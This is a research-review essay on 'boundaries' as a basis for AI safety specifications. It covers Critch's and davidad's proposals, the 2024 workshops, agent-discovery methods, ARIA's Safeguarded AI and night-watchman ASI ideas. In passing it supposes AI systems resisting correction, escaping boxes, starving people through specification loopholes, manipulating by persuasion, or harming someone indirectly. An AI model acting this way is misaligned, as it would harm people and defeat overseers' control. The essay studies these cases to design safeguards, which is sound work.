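Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono organised the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, held on 10–12 February 2024, to find research directions and practical projects. Lakin lists thirteen attendees, including Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Jeff Beck, Manuel Baltieri and davidad, who wanted to use boundaries in a safety specification. davidad had hoped that Critch and the other participants could begin to formalise "boundary protocols", the conditions under which one system may cross another's boundary.

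The Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the event. Lakin (2023) planned for "chefs", who had long thought about boundaries, to choose projects for "cooks", who had time to carry them out. The blogger Scott Alexander then granted $40,000, about enough for four cooks for a month, but most of it went to a second workshop. Lakin gave out the remaining $10,000 or so, including $3,000 for Baltieri to travel from Japan to a conference and $3,000 for work on autonomy and boundaries by Thomas Cederborg, who had criticised Part 1.

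The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop, held in Berkeley in April 2024, was supposed to produce a concrete mathematical model. Few people attended both events, and davidad, who had asked for the second one, couldn't come. Miyazono estimated that about 40% of the participants were from applied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together, and another 40% from artificial life. He had to moderate much of the workshop and later said it had been hubris to think he knew enough mathematics to do so.

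On the second day Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, and the group liked it so much that they shifted the rest of the workshop towards the subject. That afternoon several participants tried to write down what every word and symbol in the talk meant. As Sophie Libkind describes in Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, Virgo had been thinking of the agent and the environment as ordinary sets, while his listeners had been silently translating his symbols into several different mathematical frameworks. The participants, who had come to discuss boundaries, found that they didn't agree on what "system" or "dynamics" meant.

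Libkind concluded that organisers of any later workshop should settle the basic vocabulary beforehand. She proposed definitions from a theory by David Jaz Myers, in which every system has an interface and systems combine through their interfaces. These definitions would have helped the conversation, but they take the interface as given, and where to put the interface is much of what Critch's theory has to explain. She also listed "part of the system" among the terms that still needed definitions.

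The organisers had learned from the first workshop to set aside a long block of time for writing. Besides Libkind's post, the workshop produced a post on nondeterminism and two pieces by Martin Biehl, one of them on generalising the law of requisite variety (roughly, that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter).

In his retrospective, Miyazono distinguishes two kinds of boundary, and this is perhaps the most useful distinction to come out of the event. Membranes separate an agent's body from its surroundings, while what he calls viability regimes separate the conditions in which the agent does well from those in which it does badly. For a person, skin is a membrane, and the range of body temperatures that a person can survive is a viability regime. Someone locked out on a winter night can get too cold to survive while their skin stays intact.

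Virgo's subject led to two papers by Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Matteo Capucci. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the control theory result that a controller able to cancel out a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. It shows that this kind of model is a special case of a form of Bayesian reasoning that uses possibilities instead of probabilities. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, and the interpretation is the observer's. This caution about models and reality is consistent with *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, which Baltieri co-wrote. Both 2025 papers begin with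 an agent and an environment that are already separate, so they don't help find the boundary between them.

### Finding agents by experiment and from data

Another way to look for agents is to change things and watch what happens. Google DeepMind (2022) described agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the way their actions influence the world changes. This definition does exclude rocks, since a rock would roll downhill whatever lay at the bottom. Grasshoppers might learn or evolve to do something else if hopping away from shadows began to lead them into danger.

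*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into three algorithms. The first uses data from causal experiments to draw a graph that includes, for each ordinary variable, a second variable representing the mechanism that sets it. The second uses that graph to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its utilities, meaning the outcomes it pursues. The third converts the second's output back into a graph of mechanisms. The paper proves that all three are correct under its assumptions.

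However, the researcher has to choose the variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because it can find an agent in one version of a model and none in an essentially identical version, depending on whether the mechanisms appear as variables. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure, based on how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. Critics have since found that this measure gives strange results in some contrived cases and is impossible to compute in others.

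Neither method follows a grasshopper across a meadow, but Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is designed for that kind of problem. It uses observations of many small elements over time to label each one as interior, boundary or environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, so the algorithm can track an object that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings. It favours the labellings that make the overall behaviour simplest to describe.

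Beck and Ramstead tested it on four simple systems: a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls), a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. It correctly labelled the components of all four. The fuse is the most relevant because the flame moves along it and the flame's matter is constantly replaced. This is good evidence that a blanket can move, although a flame on a fuse can travel in only one direction. The result also makes it easier to answer a commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* who asked how the theory would handle a baby, whose boundary forms gradually.

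The algorithm looks for objects in general, so it doesn't distinguish agents from other objects, such as flames. Beck and Ramstead also count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside. Critch's decision rule has to predict the viscera as well, so two animals that behave identically could still need different rules.

Zarncke's program in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* is designed to find agents specifically. It groups variables, then tests each group for a blanket. Zarncke tested it on simulated agents that were simple state machines (programs that switch between a few fixed states) in a shared environment. The program needed many samples and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke rewrote the agents to avoid rare changes. That made the test easier than real data would be. The post gives no accuracy figures, and Zarncke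 says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

Large language models could be especially difficult to find this way. A model may run on many computers and depend on human operators, and if the program misses a variable that influences several parts of such a system, it can draw the boundary in the wrong place. Zarncke also proposes ways to identify an agent's memory and goals after locating it, but has not implemented them. An internal variable would count as memory if adding its past values to the agent's present state and inputs improved predictions of the agent's next internal state. A variable that merely changes slowly could also pass this test.

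*An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* (2026) also deals with a question that arises after a boundary is drawn, namely what the agent's goals are. It defines them as events that are likely according to the agent's model of itself, but only if the agent acts to bring them about. By this definition, staying fed is a goal for most people but getting older isn't. The post refers readers to Critch's work from 2022 and a later treatment by Demski for the division between the agent and the rest of the world.

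## Boundaries as a rule for AI

Even a perfect method for finding boundaries would not give an AI a reason to respect them. Critch argues for respecting them in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He suspects that colonies of living things, even fairly arbitrary ones, tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries, because a rule is easier to share when everyone can check it. Outsiders can in principle measure infiltration, whereas they usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. Very different systems might therefore agree to respect boundaries even if they could agree on little else. Critch calls this speculation, though he thinks a theorem could be proved along these lines.

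Critch mentions one precedent, the Belmont Report, which sets out principles for American scientists who experiment on people. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report requires it to respect people's autonomy. So people can agree on such a rule and bind a powerful institution with it. The example is weaker evidence about arbitrary colonies, since humans wrote this rule for other humans.

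One commenter objected that preferences are also part of the world and can be as visible as boundaries, for example when anyone can read a program's source code. The commenter granted that human preferences are usually harder to see, and that a hidden preference probably lies behind a boundary that is easier to find. So Critch's approach still has an advantage in most cases, provided the parties draw the boundary in the same place.

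### Crossing a boundary and violating it

A rule against all boundary crossings would forbid vaccinations. Critch distinguishes crossings from violations with the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey opens up too, the DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. If Alex forces its way in, the same DNA may cross, but the crossing is a violation because it overrides Bailey's decision rule.

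A system can also open up to something that harms it. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, which Lakin posted in January 2024, pointed out that cells often let viruses in, and asked how to distinguish this from taking in food without referring to the cell's preferences. Critch's account allows a partial answer, since a well-fed cell keeps behaving as its decision rule predicts, while an infected one starts making viruses. This answer is less helpful for people, because someone who loses their savings to a persuasive salesman may behave much as before.

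### Corrigibility and the electrician

In December 2022 Critch applied boundaries to a list of open problems in AI alignment, including corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He described an incorrigible AI as one that defends a boundary around its own processing too well for people to get through. In his account, a corrigible AI opens that boundary and makes itself vulnerable. It must also respect a boundary on the human side by not meddling with people's thinking about whether to correct it.

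A full solution would specify how and when the AI should open up. It would need some care, because an AI that opened up to everyone would also open up to thieves. Critch doesn't have a full solution, but he hopes to learn general principles from embryos, whose cells open and close channels to one another as they build a body.

Another problem on the list was consequentialism, choosing actions purely by their results. Critch prefers what he calls scoped consequentialism, in which an agent pursues a goal but both thinks and acts only within a given scope. His example is an electrician, who may make the repairs you agreed to but may not sneak into your home and unplug your heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

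An electrician can overstep even while working only on electrical things, for example by setting up your broken thermostat to email your mother from your account, which contributes nothing to the repair. Critch allows for small lapses, such as making a joke after overhearing you discuss *Game of Thrones* on the phone.

He advises against combining the scope and the goal in a single objective. One reason to agree is that if the electrician only lost points for breaking into your home, a large enough benefit would justify the break-in.

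Critch also used boundaries to discuss confining an AI to a "box", learned systems that develop goals of their own, limits on side effects and over-optimisation, changes in human preferences, and counterfactuals in decision theory.

### davidad's safety specification

davidad wanted a rule precise enough for a computer to check. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), proposed that AI services help people build a formal model of the world that people can understand, and then help them express what they want in the model's language. A learning algorithm would search for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a formally verified checker would establish how well the policy performs across the whole range of possibilities that the model allows. A bargaining procedure would choose among the policies, and the people affected would review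 the choice before anyone deployed it. The plan aims only to get humanity through the period when AI could cause a catastrophe, and leaves larger questions about human values for later.

The plan rests on four hypotheses, and boundaries enter through the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden.) It concerns a set of features of finite trajectories, which are histories of limited length in the world-model. Each feature gives every trajectory a score no higher than zero:

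$$f_i:\{\text{finite trajectories}\}\to(-\infty,0],\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

The hypothesis is that there is such a set for which all of the following hold:

- People can understand the features.
- We can be reasonably confident that if all the scores are near 0, existential safety is highly probable.
- With high probability, it is feasible to bring all the scores to 0 using technologies within the reach of science.

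The ceiling at zero matters because an AI gets no credit for going further. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) requires any safety specification to have such a limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely and has no reason to keep optimising. davidad compares the hypothesis to protecting someone's hearing, which can be done without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

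He was optimistic largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. He thought it plausible that some natural property Q lies between everything that an idealised humanity would want and the bare minimum:

$$\text{all the principles an idealised humanity would endorse}\;\Rightarrow\;Q\;\Rightarrow\;\text{don't kill everyone}$$

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 dialogue with Lakin, davidad agreed that the method is first to locate the important boundaries in the world, mainly those around people, and then to protect them. He hoped this would lead to formal prohibitions on harming people and disrespecting their autonomy, and perhaps on excluding them from cooperation.

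The rule covers deaths from violence and pandemics, because the cause comes from outside. It doesn't cover cancer, which grows inside the Markov blanket. An AI that removed a tumour would itself be crossing the boundary. davidad agreed that the specification would need separate clauses for things like clean air and water.

### What the rule would forbid

In a comment on Lakin's January 2024 post, a reader listed some awkward cases and asked which of them count as "piercing" a membrane. davidad replied that piercing a boundary means increasing the prediction error of the model that treats the system as bounded, relative to the best model that uses the same variables but lets influence cross freely. This is close to the description error in Critch's definition.

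| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Speech comes in through the senses as usual |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals have to cover food and water |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not a counterfactual effect |
| Encasing a house in concrete with someone inside | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
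| Giving someone food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advertisement | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works like ordinary human persuasion |

The second row is alarming because an AI could starve a city without breaking the rule. Whether starvation counts as a violation also depends on the model. A model that includes the effects of hunger on the body predicts the deaths without any leak across the boundary, but if the model was built only from observations of well-fed people, its error will rise sharply. Keeping people alive therefore depends largely on the separate clauses about food and water.

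davidad called the last row a weak point of the concept, because existing advertising is already "pretty bad" and a superhuman persuader could be much worse. One remedy he suggested is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, with human-level AIs vetoing any action that amounts to a message. That would also prevent such a system from explaining itself or asking what people want. Another is a test for deception, which would require a model of people's beliefs.

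Another commenter thought no definition could work. If a membrane is narrow, there will be easy ways to torture someone without piercing it. If it is wide enough to prevent them all, people's membranes will overlap and everyone will constantly pierce everyone else's, so the rule will depend mainly on some theory of implied consent. Someone replied, correctly, that the commenter had made a claim about all possible membranes without proving it, but davidad's answers fit the claim about narrow membranes rather well.

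### Consent and boundary protocols

A surgeon removing a tumour cuts through the patient's skin. The patient may have agreed to this, but a rule that only measures piercing doesn't account for agreements. As davidad told Lakin, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, and neither surgeon nor patient could do anything about it. Avoiding this requires boundary protocols, which are rules for permitted crossings. Davidad hoped the first workshop would begin to formalise them. He considered Critch's full vision of these protocols strictly better than his own plan, but said he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

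The paramecia show why this is difficult. Alex and Bailey both open up at the moment of the exchange, so an observer can check whether each one's decision rule is still working. A surgical patient, however, agrees days in advance and is unconscious when the operation starts. A protocol would have to record the earlier decision, limit it to the agreed operation, and let the patient withdraw it. It would also have to exclude consent obtained by manipulation, which raises the problem of advertising again.

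An agreement can also make a failure to act count as a boundary violation. A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines, so that people die without anyone having touched them. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised to support them, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This extension of the concept is reasonable, but it makes people's safety depend on the AI having made a promise.

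### Hurting Steve without touching him

Thomas Cederborg's objection to Part 1 featured a zealot called Steve. His later argument is about a different Steve, the victim of an AI that wants to hurt him but refuses to pierce his membrane. So the AI creates minds that Steve would care about, hurts them, and makes sure he never finds out. Nothing Steve does or experiences changes, so there is no infiltration. The AI doesn't need to read his mind either, because somebody who already knew Steve could tell it what he cares about.

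davidad's rule might prevent this particular cruelty, since the new minds could have boundaries of their own. But in a comment from January 2023, which Lakin's compilation reproduces, davidad wrote of defending the boundaries of "existing sentient beings", and that phrase leaves out minds that the AI creates later.

Cederborg accepts that designers could patch this hole, but he expects a clever AI to find others that no human has thought of, just as it might escape any box humans could build. Stretching Steve's membrane to cover everything he cares about won't work if everyone is to have the same kind of membrane, because people who care about the same thing can want incompatible things done to it. For example, two people may both love a historical monument but disagree completely about what should be done with it.

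Cederborg concludes that the protection must already apply when the AI adopts its preferences about Steve, because a membrane that begins later can't stop the AI from wanting to hurt him. He considers this necessary but far from sufficient, since an AI that doesn't want to hurt Steve may still ruin his monument.

The argument is persuasive for an autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people, but davidad planned to keep superintelligent systems in a box and extract only plans that are for limited tasks and verifiably meet the safety criteria. His architecture still has a step that bargains over people's preferences, however, some of which will be about Steve.

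### What moral philosophers already knew

The philosopher William D'Alessandro pointed out that boundary-based rules have a lot in common with libertarian ethics, which philosophers have debated at least since Robert Nozick in the 1970s. He encouraged enthusiasts to read that literature instead of starting from scratch.

Nozick held that rights limit what each of us may do, so nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent several similar violations by others. Boundary theorists must also decide whether violating one boundary is permissible if it prevents more violations. The commenter who described the automated economy also argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. Lakin wondered whether the theory should aim to minimise the total number of violations, but backed away because this was too close to utilitarianism. davidad's architecture would follow Nozick's approach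 during an initial period of building, when only the AI's own effects on the features would count.

D'Alessandro also recommended the literature on republicanism, the view that freedom requires the absence of both interference and domination. A slave whose master never interferes is still a slave, and by the same reasoning, people could be unfree under an AI that is able to cross all their boundaries but never does.

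A commenter on davidad's dialogue with Lakin raised further cases. It is unclear when a foetus or baby acquires its own boundary. If a body's boundary exists to keep its metabolism going, euthanasia may always count as a violation. And everyone breathes out carbon dioxide that others breathe in, so the rule has to allow people to put some amount of a toxin into each other. Counting bits measures the size of such an intrusion but doesn't determine how much people should tolerate. The commenter suggested choosing some boundaries by preference, starting with those that the law already protects. This would make the rule easier to adopt, but it gives up some of the objectivity that attracted Critch to boundaries.

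### From boundaries to limits on harm

davidad took his plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. In March 2024 he added a note to his original post, calling it largely outdated and directing readers to his ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme's funding at £59 million.

The programme kept the world-model, the specification and the proof, but its specifications are about harm. The example that Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives is roughly the following, where ε is a small number:

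$$P(\text{someone is harmed, but would not have been if the AI had done nothing})\le\varepsilon$$

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, from the same year, also treats the specification mainly as a problem of defining harm, and concedes that "harm" is vague and has controversial edge cases. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's current thesis, still compares the AI with one that does nothing. The thesis doesn't use Critch's boundaries.

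The new formula has the same limitation as the old rule, because an AI that withholds a cure satisfies both. Most people would say that a doctor on duty who ignores a heart attack does harm, while a passing farmer who can't help does not. A definition of harm therefore needs a default action for each of them, and doing nothing is the wrong default for the doctor. Lakin once suggested that boundaries could supply these defaults. Under this proposal, nobody may force anyone else to do anything, and people then take on extra duties by agreement, as doctors do. This would make boundaries part of the definition of harm, but Ammann's thesis contains nothing similar.

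The programme has since moved further from davidad's original purpose. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, davidad said that every leading model of the past twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop abilities that would soon arrive anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. A firewall was one of Critch's first examples of a boundary, but its specification concerns network traffic and requires no theory of living systems. davidad did not mention boundaries in Critch's sense in the interview.

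By mid-2026 he had become a technical advisor and Nora Ammann had replaced him as programme director. She argues in her thesis that international agreement on checking powerful AI in this way has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

### The night watchman

The idea of an AI that guards boundaries has lasted better outside ARIA. In 2022 davidad proposed a "night-watchman" AI, a name he traces to Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Its objective was to be the worst score of any citizen:

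$$U=\min_i\,\min(b_i,r_i)$$

Here *b* is zero if nobody violates the citizen's boundaries and negative otherwise, and *r* is zero unless the citizen lacks basic resources. Such an AI would never sacrifice one person to make others slightly safer. But if Ann's score is −3 and cannot be improved, the AI is indifferent to whether Ben's score is 0 or −2. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis avoids this by requiring every feature to be near zero.

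Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, reached a similar idea independently in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025). His artificial superintelligence (ASI) would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that might threaten the peace, but would leave one-off murders to the police. Neyman assumes that people have already learned to build an AI they can trust, and proposes what to do with it.

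Neyman's boundaries are mostly national borders, and he expects governments to negotiate over them. He thinks the agreement might have to include an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign, though he would regret that. Measuring information could not settle Taiwan's status, so Critch's hope that parties could agree on boundaries because they can measure them does not extend to this case.

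The night watchman would also block extortion during negotiations, which would have protected Ann's workshop from Ben. A commenter noticed that this changes the disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail. Today countries can go to war, and once war is impossible, a great deal depends on what replaces it. On Earth, the fallback could be existing property rights, but nobody yet owns the rest of the universe, so it has no existing boundaries to use.
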